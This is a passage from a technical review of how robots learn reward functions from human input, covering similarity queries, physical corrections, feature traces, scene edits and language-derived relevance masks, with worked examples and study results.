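Autoencoder training improved the rewards that SIRL learned in GridRobot but made them worse in JacoRobot. Each of GridRobot's 19 input numbers contributes to one of the four features, so a network that records its input faithfully keeps most of what matters. Most of JacoRobot's input consists of the positions and rotations of parts of the arm that the person doesn't care about, but an autoencoder records them anyway. Bobu and colleagues attribute the poor result to the input's size and the correlations within it.

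### The user study

Bobu and colleagues then recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 from their campus, most with a technical background. The participants worked with the simulated arm on a screen, where they could rotate the view, replay each movement and see its path as a line. The researchers removed the figure of the person from the scene and kept two features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. In advance, they described both features to the participants and gave examples of preferences someone might have.

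After some practice, each participant answered 100 similarity queries. Each participant then answered 100 preference queries with an assigned scenario in mind, for example that there is smoke in the kitchen and the mug is empty, so the arm should stay far from the table and close to the laptop. The researchers trained one embedding on all 1,000 similarity answers. For each participant, they trained a separate reward on 70% of that person's preference answers and tested it on the other 30%. They compared the embedding only with the random network, which had been the best realistic alternative in simulation.

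The SIRL embedding was about twice as predictive of the two features as the random one (p < 0.0001). The differences in preference accuracy were less clear. The F statistic in the table compares the gap between the two methods' average scores with the spread of scores within each method. Chance alone typically produces a value near 1. The last column converts F into the share of the variation in scores due to the choice of method.

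| Preference answers used | F(1, 18) | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants' own | 6.02 | 0.025 | 25% |
| The participants' own, with an embedding trained on the other nine people | 4.75 | 0.043 | 21% |
| Simulated answers for ten rewards | 16.11 | below 0.001 | 47% |

For the middle row, the researchers left one participant out, trained the embedding on the similarity answers of the other nine, and tested it on the preferences of the tenth. The accuracy was almost the same as with everyone included, so a robot may be able to use an embedding trained on the answers of people other than its user. But all ten participants had heard the same description of the same two features, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a new user who cares about something the others ignored.

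SIRL's advantage was much smaller than in simulation. Bobu and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of judging an arm's movements on a screen. SIRL also did slightly better for the six participants whose scenario involved both table and laptop, which suggests that the embedding had not fully separated the two features. An embedding that blends the two distances would help to predict preferences that depend on both, but would get in the way when only one matters.

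### Whether people judge similarity by the features that matter

Some participants' reports raise doubts about the premise. They said the interface was misleading, because trajectories that looked alike from one angle looked different from another. Random mistakes of this kind would cancel out over many answers, but a shared bias would remain. If most people kept the opening camera view, the embedding could encode how close two paths appear on the screen, an irrelevant feature that the queries would have introduced. Bobu and colleagues call for better interfaces.

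Participants also struggled to trade off the two features. Suppose trajectory Q differs from trajectory P only in height above the table, by 0.4, and trajectory R differs from P only in distance from the laptop, by 0.3. Someone who gives both features equal importance will pair P with R, but someone who counts laptop distance double will pair P with Q. The answer depends on how much each feature matters to the person, which similarity queries were supposed to leave out.

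An embedding trained on the second person's answers would stretch the laptop feature, but the damage may be limited because a reward learned later could compensate with a smaller weight. With few preference answers, though, a penalty on squared weights biases the reward towards whichever feature varies most, as in the earlier lamp example. And if people give a feature almost no importance when they judge similarity, the embedding may drop it, and no later weight can restore it.

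Bobu and colleagues concede that similarity queries, like preference queries, get harder when several important features change at once. But they argue that a preference for one task may ignore a feature that matters in another, whereas a similarity judgement draws on the person's general sense of what matters across tasks. The user study could not really test this because the researchers had supplied that general sense and, by their own account, had almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. They propose a study of people who already live with a robot and are not told what to look for.

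The triplet loss assumes that the distance between two trajectories does not depend on what else the person sees. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky reported experiments in which changing one item in a set altered judgements about the others. He asked people which of three faces was most like a neutral face. When the choices were a frowning face and two smiling ones, 44% picked the frowning face and 42% picked a particular smiling one. When a second frowning face replaced the other smiling one, 12% picked the original frowning face and 80% picked the smiling one. Similarly, when people chose the country most like Austria from Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky thought that people group the items first, and then give more weight to the features they grouped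 them by.

Tversky's pattern could also arise without context changing anyone's sense of similarity. Suppose half of all people think a neutral face is more like a frown and half think it is more like a smile. If the options are one frown and two smiles, the second group splits its votes between the smiles, so the frown gets more votes than either. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this explanation by having people rank the options as well as choose one, since vote-splitting doesn't affect which of two faces a person ranks higher. Their preregistered replications reproduced Tversky's pattern, with an average effect of 4.75%, but their combined data showed no effect once they removed vote-splitting. This weakens the case that similarity shifts with context, at least for faces and countries. SIRL still faces the milder problem that people disagree,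 which matters because everyone's answers train one shared embedding.

Tversky also observed that people sometimes find overall similarity hard to judge for artificial items that vary in separable ways, such as lines of different lengths and angles. They may rely on one property or change the relative weights when the context changes. Countries and people, by contrast, are familiar wholes, and most of us have a rough sense of how alike two of them are. This observation fits the robot studies better, because robot trajectories that vary in height and laptop distance are much more like the lines. SIRL's participants described the same difficulty.

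The wording of the question may also matter. Bobu and colleagues treat picking the two most similar trajectories as equivalent to picking the odd one out. The two are equivalent if people compare fixed distances, but Tversky's results suggest that people don't always do this. When he asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, 67% chose East and West Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70% also chose the Germanys. He concluded that people attend more to shared features when judging similarity and more to distinguishing features when judging difference. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) learns what makes behaviours different so that an algorithm can search for a varied collection of them. In its method, people are asked both questions about each set of three behaviours.

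An instruction can narrow the comparison without naming features. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) had people watch three short clips and choose the odd one out, telling them to "focus on what the people are doing". This rules out clothes and scenery but lets people decide which aspects of the action matter. A robot could ask people to compare how safely an arm carries a mug, but someone would still have to choose safety as the basis for comparison.

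### Learning from what people try out

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, object that answering similarity queries is a chore unrelated to the user's own task. They instead collected similar data from people who were already customising a robot. In their study, 25 participants followed their own preferences to design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps find lost items. To show that the robot was searching, for example, they chose from thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. An interface displayed up to 100 options at once, and participants tried the promising ones on the robot.

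The method, CLEA, assumes that the options a person tried have something in common, as do the ones they ignored. It draws two options from one group and one from the other, then trains on these triplets with the same two-way loss as SIRL. Participants spent about nine seconds on each option they tried, compared with 27 seconds to pick a favourite from a set of three. They tried about 73 options each, and each option could form triplets with the many they had ignored.

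This is a looser use of the premise, because two ignored sounds may have nothing in common except that neither suited the task, and people often tried things that seemed unrelated to what they eventually chose. Even so, the features transferred to 42 new people who ranked behaviours by preference. Dennler and colleagues fitted linear rewards in 15 conditions that varied the type of signal and the size of the embedding. A version of CLEA learned preferences best in 13 of them, 12 with an added autoencoder loss and one without.

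For head movements, however, an untrained random network tied with two versions of CLEA for the best accuracy when a neural network learned the reward. Dennler and colleagues also found that autoencoder losses often helped with video and sound but could hurt with sequences of joint positions. A gesture of fear and one of excitement use nearly the same joint positions, so learning to reconstruct the movements gives them similar features, even though people want to keep the two signals apart. This finding agrees with SIRL's results in JacoRobot. The study didn't compare CLEA with similarity queries, so it doesn't show which source of data gives better features.

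### Fewer or better-chosen queries

SIRL needed up to 1,000 answers for an arm with four relevant features. Bobu and colleagues picked their queries at random, and suggest that a robot could do better by choosing them. Random selection is especially wasteful when items vary widely. *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (2020) points out that a random handful of photographs might include a fire engine, a banana and a squid, and that people tend to answer idiosyncratically or at random when comparing such different things. It instead uses the current embedding to pick the queries with the greatest expected information gain, meaning those expected to most reduce uncertainty about the embedding.

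Suppose a robot assigns a 50% probability to the elbow's position mattering. It shows a person three trajectories and asks which two are most similar. G and H move the mug identically but hold the elbow differently, while K has the same elbow position as G but moves the mug slightly differently. If the elbow matters, the person should pair G with K. If not, they should pair G with H. If people give the expected answer 90% of the time and the other of these two answers 10% of the time, the query provides about 0.53 bits of information on average. If the expected answer is the same whether or not the elbow matters, the query provides no information about the elbow, however reliable the person is.

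The robot can also update the embedding as it discovers new behaviours. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this for algorithms that search for many good, varied solutions. Random early solutions are often poor, and the differences among them may not be the ones that matter among good solutions. So the method keeps collecting similarity judgements on the solutions it finds and retrains the embedding on them. On a simulated arm, it scored 72.5 out of 100 for the quality and variety of everything it found. A version that collected all its judgements at the start scored 54.5, and a search that used the true measure of difference scored 74.8. In a maze, the three scores were 42.0, 35.6 and 42.7, but the advantage over the version with only initial judgements disappeared when the researchers scored only the final collection (22.5 against 23.7).

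Bobu and colleagues similarly propose that a robot build its embedding in stages so that later queries can concentrate on specific features. But programs gave the similarity judgements in both of these tasks, so the results don't show whether real people would find the later queries easier. Ding and colleagues also found that the search did better when the embedding was more accurate on similarity judgements it hadn't trained on. A robot could use that accuracy to decide when to stop asking.

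Another way to save effort is to get more from each answer. If a person ranks eight trajectories by their similarity to a ninth, the ranking implies 28 pairwise comparisons. *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019) extends active selection to these larger queries. *Active Learning of Ordinal Embeddings* (2022) tested nine-item queries by having people compare scenes from football matches, and repeated some queries to check how consistent the answers were. Bobu and colleagues suggest an easier but less direct check, response time, since their participants took much longer over some queries than others and slow answers may be less reliable.

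Sorting behaviours into classes yields even more triplets. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) asked a person to sort the movement patterns of simulated robot swarms into classes, such as circling or spreading out. Sorting thirty behaviours into three classes of ten produces 2,700 triplets, each with two behaviours from one class and one from another. However, the person treats everything in a class as alike, and many of the triplets repeat the same information.

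The gain in their experiments was small. They measured how often the embedding placed two behaviours of the same class closer together than two of different classes. A network trained on altered copies of swarm images, without human labels, did this 86.5% of the time for robots with one sensor and 72.1% for robots with two. Adding human labels and a filter that removed dull behaviours from the data raised these figures to 88.1% and 74.3%, though part of that gain may come from the filter.

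It is also uncertain how many queries active selection would save a robot. *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information* (2015) reduces the number of queries by using what is already known about the items, and a robot has plenty of such information in its records of each movement. But according to *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (2019), elaborate schemes for choosing triplets often fail to beat random choice significantly, though the paper proposes its own scheme based on how uncertain the embedding is about each triplet. For robot trajectories, the gain probably depends on whether the robot can construct cases like G, H and K, where only one or two things change, or has to choose among recorded movements that differ in everything.

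## Teaching one feature at a time, by moving the robot or the scene

The query about G, H and K could reveal whether the elbow matters because G and H differ in nothing else. The same reasoning applies when people change a behaviour themselves. Suppose a behaviour has ten features and any of them might matter, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of relevant features. If a person improves the behaviour by changing all ten at once, the robot can rule out only the set in which nothing matters. If the person improves it by changing a single feature, that feature must be relevant, and the robot can rule out the 512 sets that leave it out. A change to all ten that the person didn't mind would also be very informative, since it would suggest that none of them matter, but people seldom show a robot changes that make no difference.

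### Pushing the arm

A person who sees a robot doing something wrong may simply push it. Under the most common control scheme, the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treated the push as evidence about the reward. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, set out such a method in full. The robot takes its planned path τ, bends it in the direction of the push, and spreads the bend over the neighbouring points while keeping the start and end fixed. It assumes that the person intended the resulting trajectory, τₕ, and updates its weights by

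new w = w + α(φ(τₕ) − φ(τ))

where α sets the size of the step. Features that increased under the push gain weight, and features that decreased lose it. Ten people tried this on a real arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. They spent less time and effort on corrections than they did with an arm that only gave way.

Each of those tasks had only one unknown weight. When several weights are unknown, the side effects of a push also change the reward. Suppose the person pushes the mug off path B, which goes straight over the laptop, and the features change as follows (with α = 1 and invented numbers).

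| Feature | Change under the push | Update to every weight | Update to one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilt | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Closeness to the laptop | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Closeness to the person | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |

The person only wanted to protect the laptop, but the full update also adds a reward for tilt and for closeness to the person. The last column shows the result of updating only the feature that changed most, a rule from *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018). According to the paper's abstract, given in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), real users' corrections don't isolate exactly what is wrong, and users performed better when they taught one feature at a time.

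Losey and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the person means to change one feature at each moment. If that feature is i, an ideal push would change the features in the same direction as changing weight i would. They then assume that changing a weight mostly changes its own feature, so the feature the person most likely meant to change is the one that changed most. This approximation is poor when features are coupled. For example, if a lamp is beside the laptop, increasing the weight on distance from the laptop also moves the mug farther from the lamp.

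In simulation, the two updates gave identical results when the person pushed perfectly. Another simulated person wanted a cup carried lower but tended to pull it towards their own body by accident. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps with the full update and 3.56 with the one-feature rule.

The rule helps only when the intended change is the largest. If the person sits beside the laptop, a push meant to move the robot away from the laptop might reduce closeness to the laptop by 0.2 but increase closeness to the person by 0.3. The robot would then attribute the whole correction to closeness to the person. The comparison also depends on how an engineer scales the features, so Losey and colleagues normalise them to have the same sensitivity.

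### When no known feature explains the push

If closeness to the laptop isn't on the robot's list of features, either update will change the weight of something else. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot then estimates which of its possible rewards is correct without checking whether any of them is correct.

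One check is whether the push was an efficient way to produce the changes in the known features. In their 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues estimate the robot's confidence in its features as

β ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

where a is the person's push and a* is the push that would have produced the same feature changes most efficiently. Suppose the robot knows only about height. The person pushes sideways with a strength of 5, which happens to raise the mug slightly, and an upward push with a strength of 1 would have raised it just as much. Taking the constant of proportionality as 1, the confidence is 1/(25 − 1), or about 0.04. An almost vertical push with a strength of 1.5 would give 1/(2.25 − 1) = 0.8. Below a threshold, which they set at 0.1, the robot concludes that it lacks a feature.

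If a person pushed an earlier robot because of a feature it lacked, the robot could only ignore the push or stop. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method, FERL, in which the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature.

### Feature traces

To teach a feature, the person gives several feature traces, which are short movements from where the feature is strongly present to where it is absent. For the laptop, they place the gripper directly above it and move the gripper away until the distance feels comfortable. They then repeat the movement in other directions and from other heights. To teach the robot to keep a cup upright, they start with the cup upside down and turn it the right way up.

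A neural network φ learns to turn each state into one number, the strength of the feature. Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards, so P(s ≻ s′) is the predicted probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′. The loss is

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

The left-hand sum covers every pair of states in the same trace, with s earlier than s′, and pushes the feature's value down along the trace. The right-hand sum covers pairs of starting states and pairs of final states from different traces. Its penalty is smallest when both states in a pair have the same feature value, so all traces should start at the same high value and end at the same low one.

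Suppose φ is 0.9 above the laptop and 0.4 near its edge. If the person moved from the first state to the second, the pair adds 0.47 to the loss. If they moved the other way, it adds 0.97, and training would push the two values toward the opposite order.

A few traces produce many comparisons. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces of that length contain 4,650. The same ten traces provide only 90 pairs that join two starts or two ends, so Bobu and colleagues repeat these pairs and weight them more heavily to give them enough influence on training.

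A single trace doesn't isolate one feature. As the gripper moves right from the laptop, its closeness to the laptop falls, but so does its distance from the table's right-hand edge, so either feature could explain the trace. On a trace to the left, closeness to the laptop still falls but distance from that edge grows, so distance from the edge no longer fits. Isolating the feature therefore takes varied traces, and Bobu and colleagues note that giving the same trace ten times is no better than giving it once.

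The robot scales the finished feature to run from 0 to 1 and adds it to the reward with a weight of zero. It then updates the reward again using the push it couldn't explain. If the push lowered the new laptop feature from 0.9 to 0.5, a step with α = 1 changes its weight from 0 to −0.4, and the robot plans a new path. Under the one-feature rule, the new feature receives the whole update even if it was taught badly.

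A person can also use traces before the robot starts work, first teaching each feature separately and then giving a few demonstrations from which the robot learns the weights.

### Comparison with learning from demonstrations

Someone who knew the method taught six features to a real seven-jointed arm. Bobu and colleagues compared the learned features with the true ones in 10,000 states spread across the arm's whole reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for height above the table and for closeness to the laptop. A feature that penalised passing above two objects, and to a lesser extent between them, needed more traces, some of which had to start or end at an intermediate value that the teacher gave as a percentage.

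The alternative was a neural network that learned the reward directly from demonstrations with the maximum-entropy objective. In three tasks, the true reward depended equally on one known feature and one missing feature, and gave no weight to the cup's tilt. The network had the known features and more data, because demonstrations averaged 61 states and traces averaged 31. FERL still came closer to the true reward at every number of traces or demonstrations, up to ten. Its error fell steadily with more traces, while the network's error showed no such trend with more demonstrations. The one-feature rule makes it easier for FERL to ignore tilt, because a push attributed to the laptop cannot change the weight on tilt.

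Twelve people then taught features to a simulated arm by dragging it with a mouse. All had a technical background and practised on another feature first. Each gave ten traces for height above the table, ten for closeness to the laptop and ten for closeness to a person. The features they taught had much lower error than random ones (p < 0.0001). Their error did not differ significantly from that of features the researchers taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096), but in a study of this size that is only weak evidence that the two are equal.

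The benefit for the final reward depended on how many features the robot had to learn.

| Features the robot had to learn | Teacher | Error in the reward, compared with learning from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| One, added to a known list | expert, real arm | lower |
| One, added to a known list | study participants, simulated arm | lower |
| One to three, with no initial list | expert, real arm | lower |
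| One to three, with no initial list | study participants, simulated arm | no reliable difference |

In both comparisons with participants, the demonstrations came from an expert moving the real arm, which gave the alternative an advantage. Bobu and colleagues also blame the flat screen, which makes three-dimensional distances hard to judge. But a person at home would also give imperfect traces, and the last row suggests that the errors matter more when the reward depends entirely on taught features.

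Even with expert features, a more accurate reward didn't always lead to better movements. When the researchers taught the whole reward from scratch and planned 100 paths for each task, the two methods did not differ significantly over the three tasks together. They did differ when the researchers left out the task with a single, very simple feature, which the network had learned just as well.

### When redundant inputs spoil the feature

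Feature traces narrow down what the person is teaching, but the network can still confuse it with something else in its input. The fullest description of the scene in these experiments has 97 numbers: seven joint angles, 21 joint coordinates, six object coordinates, and 63 rotation matrix entries. The joint angles and object coordinates determine the rest, so 13 numbers would be enough in principle. Bobu and colleagues found that supplying the positions and rotations directly gave better features from less data, but with all 97 numbers, the network often picked up spurious correlations.

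The researchers therefore reduced the input to 36 numbers, made up of 27 coordinates for the joints and objects and nine entries for the gripper's rotation. Even this input significantly harmed the learning of two of the six features, closeness to the person and closeness to a laptop that was in a new position during the test. All six features had lower error when the network received only positions or only rotations, whichever suited the feature. For the feature about passing between two objects, the network learned the rough shape from the 27 coordinates, but it captured the fine detail only when the researchers cut the input to nine numbers, the positions of the gripper and the two objects.

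A person teaching a robot at home may not know which numbers the smaller input should contain. Bobu and colleagues tried to automate the choice by briefly training one network on positions and another on rotations, using half the traces. They kept whichever input predicted the other half better. This picked the right input about 85% of the time. It repaired the two damaged features on average, but a wrong choice made the feature worse. The check also relies on variety in the traces. If the gripper happened to tilt in every trace as it moved away from the laptop, the network trained on rotations would predict the second half as well as it fitted the first.

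### Moving the scene instead of the robot

Varied traces cannot separate two objects that stand side by side, like the laptop and the lamp. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* lets the person move the objects. The robot replays the same motion, and the person edits the scene until that motion becomes acceptable, for example by sliding the laptop out of the way. The length of the path, the arm's posture and its distance from the table edge stay the same, so none of them can explain the improvement. The lamp hasn't moved either, so in the earlier notation Δ₁ is nonzero while Δ₂ is zero, and the edit gives information only about the laptop's reward weight.

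The method, FERRET, collects these edits in extended reality, with a virtual robot. The person can also change an object's properties, such as by swapping a full cup for an empty one. Using a virtual robot also makes ordinary feature traces safer, since those traces begin in the states the person most wants to avoid.

To learn from edits, a network needs inputs that connect the gripper to the objects. FERRET's *relational model* describes each object by the gripper's position relative to it, its type (such as laptop or vase), and properties such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. The description also includes the properties of whatever the robot is carrying. One small network g gives each description r a score, and the model combines the scores as

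φ = softplus(T · log Σ exp(g(r)/T))

where the sum runs over the objects, T is 0.5, and softplus turns any number into a positive one. The expression inside the brackets stays close to the highest score. For two objects that score 2 and 0, it is 2.01. Because positions are relative, sliding the laptop 20 cm to the left has the same effect on its description as moving the gripper 20 cm to the right, so the model can learn from either kind of trace.

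The *graph model* represents the gripper, each object's centre and each object's corners as points in a network and passes information along the links between them. It computes the relations itself and, unlike the relational model, can represent relations between two objects.

In the main test, a cup initially stood beside the laptop. Only the laptop mattered, and it stood somewhere else when the learned feature was tested. No model identified the laptop from robot traces, and all of them learned high values around the place where the laptop and cup had originally stood. With scene edits that moved the laptop away, the relational model learned a feature close to the true one. The graph models marked too wide an area, and FERL's original network couldn't connect the feature to the laptop at all.

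The graph models did better when the laptop mattered only if the robot was carrying an open cup. This test used robot traces and no scene edits. Half the traces had an open cup, and half were "no preference" traces with a closed one, along which the feature should stay constant. The closed-cup traces are a rare kind of correction that shows what doesn't matter. FERL's network has no input for whether the cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both. The graph models had almost no error for the closed cup, which may mean that they are better at learning how an object's properties affect a preference.

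The evidence for scene edits is still preliminary. The researchers made all the traces themselves, knowing which feature they wanted to teach, and repeated each condition with five random seeds. They measured how accurate the features were, but not how a robot using them behaved. They have planned a user study but not yet run it.

### Edits that change several relations

Holding the robot still rules out its motion as an explanation, but moving one object changes that object's relation to everything else in the scene. Suppose the gripper's path passes over a laptop, and a cup stands 40 cm to the laptop's right. The person could clear the path by sliding the laptop 30 cm toward the cup or away from it.

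| Edit | Laptop's distance from the path | Laptop's distance from the cup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 cm | 40 cm |
| 30 cm to the left | 30 cm | 70 cm |
| 30 cm to the right | 30 cm | 10 cm |

The edit to the left alone does not show whether the person wanted the laptop away from the path or away from the cup. Adding the edit to the right resolves this, because only the distance from the path increases in both edits. People therefore need to vary their scene edits, just as they need to vary feature traces, but they may not do so if the table has free space on only one side.

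The relational model avoids this ambiguity by leaving relations between objects out of its input. That was right for the cup test, where only the gripper's distance from the laptop mattered, but it would be wrong for someone who wants a cup and a laptop on the same table kept apart. FERRET uses such a preference to argue for scene edits, since no movement of the robot alone can express it, but none of its three tests included one. The graph model could represent the preference, but it allows more possible explanations, which may be why its features spread too widely.

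### Features that people cannot show

Both methods require the person to know where a feature is strong and where it is weak. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants a robot to move comfortably may not know how to demonstrate comfort. They also expect traces to be awkward for strict limits, where the value jumps instead of falling gradually, and suspect people would find it harder to give informative traces for slowing down near objects than for distance.

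The study's participants taught features that the researchers had described and shown to them. A person who has just pushed the arm away from a laptop probably knows why they pushed it, but the study didn't test whether people can turn that intention into good traces. Someone who knows only that two movements feel alike could answer similarity queries, which don't require them to separate the features. Someone who can name the feature but not act it out might do better to describe it in words.

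## Using language to say what matters

A person can tell a robot what matters for a whole task with an instruction such as "keep the mug away from my laptop", which the robot can use to decide which of its inputs the reward should depend on. A person can also explain a single choice with a reason such as "I prefer this path because it stays away from my laptop", which the robot can use to decide which aspect of the behaviour to credit. The robot still needs demonstrations or preferences to learn how far away is far enough, or how much tilt the person would accept in exchange for another ten centimetres of distance.

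Minyoung Hwang and colleagues at MIT based Masked IRL on instructions, while ReCouPLe, from Minjune Hwang and colleagues at the University of Southern California, uses reasons.

### Language models that pick the features

Both methods follow earlier work in which a language model picked features for robots that imitate actions. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a task such as picking up "something to drink water out of", along with lists of 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. GPT-4 classified each item as relevant or irrelevant to the task. The robot then received an image in which the pixels of relevant objects were 1 and all others were 0. A policy trained on such images cannot rely on a distractor that GPT-4 left out, because the distractor never appears in them.

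In simulation, these policies needed fewer demonstrations than policies trained on the full images, and they performed better with new colours and extra objects. When eighteen people picked the features by hand, their choices led to similar performance but took them much longer (p < 0.001). The simulator supplied perfect outlines of the objects, but on a real four-legged robot, other models had to find and describe the objects, and most failures came from poor descriptions.

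This approach fails when the instruction leaves something out. If a person says "throw away the can" but also wants the robot to avoid electronics, the instruction doesn't tell GPT-4 to keep a laptop in the image, and the policy cannot avoid a laptop that has been removed. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ even though the instruction and the selected features are the same. GPT-4 suggests unstated preferences that could explain the difference and gives each a probability. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, the robot asks the person.

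### Asking about features as well as examples

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, brought the same idea to reward learning. In their main task, a person compares two mushrooms and also says which has the better colour, smell, weight and so on. Training minimises

(1 − β) × (loss on the mushrooms) + β × (loss on the features)

where both losses are the usual Bradley-Terry cross-entropy, and β = 0.5 worked best. The formula assumes that the reward is a sum of separate scores, one per feature. It would not suit someone who prefers footballs to basketballs but doesn't otherwise care about a ball's size, colour or bounce.

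The person also says which features mattered to their choice. The method treats any feature they don't mention as irrelevant to that choice, and makes new comparisons by swapping its value between the two options. Suppose someone prefers path A to path B "because of the laptop". The two paths also differ in height (0.5 and 0.7) and in closeness to the person (0.6 and 0.3). Swapping the heights, the closeness values or both produces three new comparisons with the same answer.

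These copies cancel the coincidence that misled the mug robot. Let w be the weight on closeness to the person and c the difference in reward due to the laptop. Ignoring height, the original answer and its swapped copy have the probabilities

1 / (1 + exp(−(c + 0.3w))) and 1 / (1 + exp(−(c − 0.3w)))

Changing the sign of w only swaps the two, so their combined log-probability stays the same. It is also concave, so for any c it is highest at w = 0, the correct weight. The original answer alone would have pushed w upwards.

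Both paths have a tilt of 0.1, so the person had no reason to mention tilt, and swapping the two values changes nothing. Peng and colleagues chose a more cautious version of the method than one that gives unmentioned features any possible value. Here, that bolder version would add comparisons with badly tilted mugs and teach the robot that tilt doesn't matter.

With simulated people, the full method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than standard preference learning, and its advantage was largest when few features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from descriptions written by real people. The researchers then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, and found the same pattern with their answers about mushrooms. People who compared every feature took longer (p = 0.03) and felt more frustrated (p = 0.01)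 than people who compared only whole mushrooms. People who also described what mattered showed no significant increase in either. This is surprising because they compared every feature too, and with only 12 people per group, it may be due to chance differences between the groups. The participants also worked from reward functions the researchers gave them, and reporting a rule they had just read is probably easier than explaining their own preferences.

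### From an instruction to a relevance mask

A robot's raw state is rarely a list of features like colour and weight. Masked IRL instead tries to identify which raw state variables matter for an instruction. It represents them with a relevance mask, a list with a one for each variable that matters and a zero for each that doesn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask looks like this:

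| State variables | How many | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the gripper | 3 | 1 |
| Rotation of the gripper | 9 | 0 |
| Position of the person | 3 | 0 |
| Position of the laptop | 3 | 1 |
| Height of the table | 1 | 0 |

GPT-4o produces the mask from the instruction and a description of the 19 variables. It is told to reason about each variable in turn and is given some geometric hints, such as which gripper axis points upwards and that distance from a bulky object like a person is best measured horizontally. An engineer would have to write similar hints for a different robot.

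Hwang and colleagues compare Masked IRL with an earlier approach they call language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL). LC-RL receives the same instruction but uses it only as an input. A frozen language model turns the instruction into numbers that scale and shift each state variable before the reward network processes it. The network could learn to scale an irrelevant variable down to zero, but only from the demonstrations, which leave the variable's relevance unclear.

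Masked IRL uses the same network and adds a penalty. For each demonstration, this is

L_mask = Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is a copy of state s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to variable j and everything else unchanged. The factor 1 − mⱼ is one for irrelevant variables and zero for relevant ones, so the network pays for every change in reward that an irrelevant variable causes. The full loss is the maximum-entropy loss plus λ times the average penalty.

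In a simplified version of the lamp example, the state variables are the distances from the laptop and the lamp. Because the lamp is always beside the laptop, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) fit the data equally well. If the mask marks the lamp as irrelevant, the average penalties per state are 0, 0.5 and 1, so training with any positive λ selects (2, 0). The penalty has the same effect as moving the lamp, but the lamp moves only in the robot's input.

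### Penalising a variable or deleting it

A simpler use of the mask is to set every irrelevant variable to zero. If GPT-4o gets the mask right, this prevents the reward from depending on those variables. But if it wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the reward cannot respond to the laptop, no matter how many demonstrations avoid it. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh the mistake.

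Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two paths, one of which passes one unit farther from the laptop. Their true weight on this distance is 2, so they take the farther path 88% of the time. The mask wrongly penalises the weight w by λ|w|/2 per choice. With λ = 0.1, training settles on a predicted probability of about 83%, five percentage points too low, which gives a weight of 1.59 instead of 2. With λ above 0.76, the penalty outweighs the data at every positive weight, so the learned weight is zero, just as with deletion. The soft penalty therefore limits the effect of a wrong mask only if λ is small enough relative to the evidence.

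The simulated test used five features: the mug's orientation and four distances, measured from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. For each feature, a simulated person could want more, want less or not care. That makes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, leaving out the case where the person cares about none of the features. The researchers trained one reward network on 40 of these preferences, then briefly fine-tuned it on 30 others. The demonstrations were randomly bent versions of the shortest path.

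Masked IRL matched or beat LC-RL whether the preferences involved few features or many. LC-RL needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach a comparable win rate, according to the abstract, though the results section gives this figure as an average. Deletion also beat LC-RL when the masks were perfect, but it did badly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Masked IRL still did better than LC-RL with GPT-4o's masks.

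Hwang and colleagues suggest that deletion failed because the masks removed variables that mattered. This is plausible, but GPT-4o missed no relevant variables in a separate check of mask quality with clear instructions. That check covered only six preferences, each about a single feature, so GPT-4o may have missed some when instructions combined several features. Deletion also changes the network's input abruptly whenever the mask varies between similar instructions, which could do harm even if no relevant variable is missing.

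### What the penalty misses

The penalty changes one variable at a time, so it can miss a reward that depends on two irrelevant variables together. For example, the reward r = s₁·s₂ is zero at the state (0, 0). It stays at zero when either s₁ or s₂ alone changes to 0.5, so both single-variable tests pass. But if both variables change to 0.5 in a new scene, the reward becomes 0.25.

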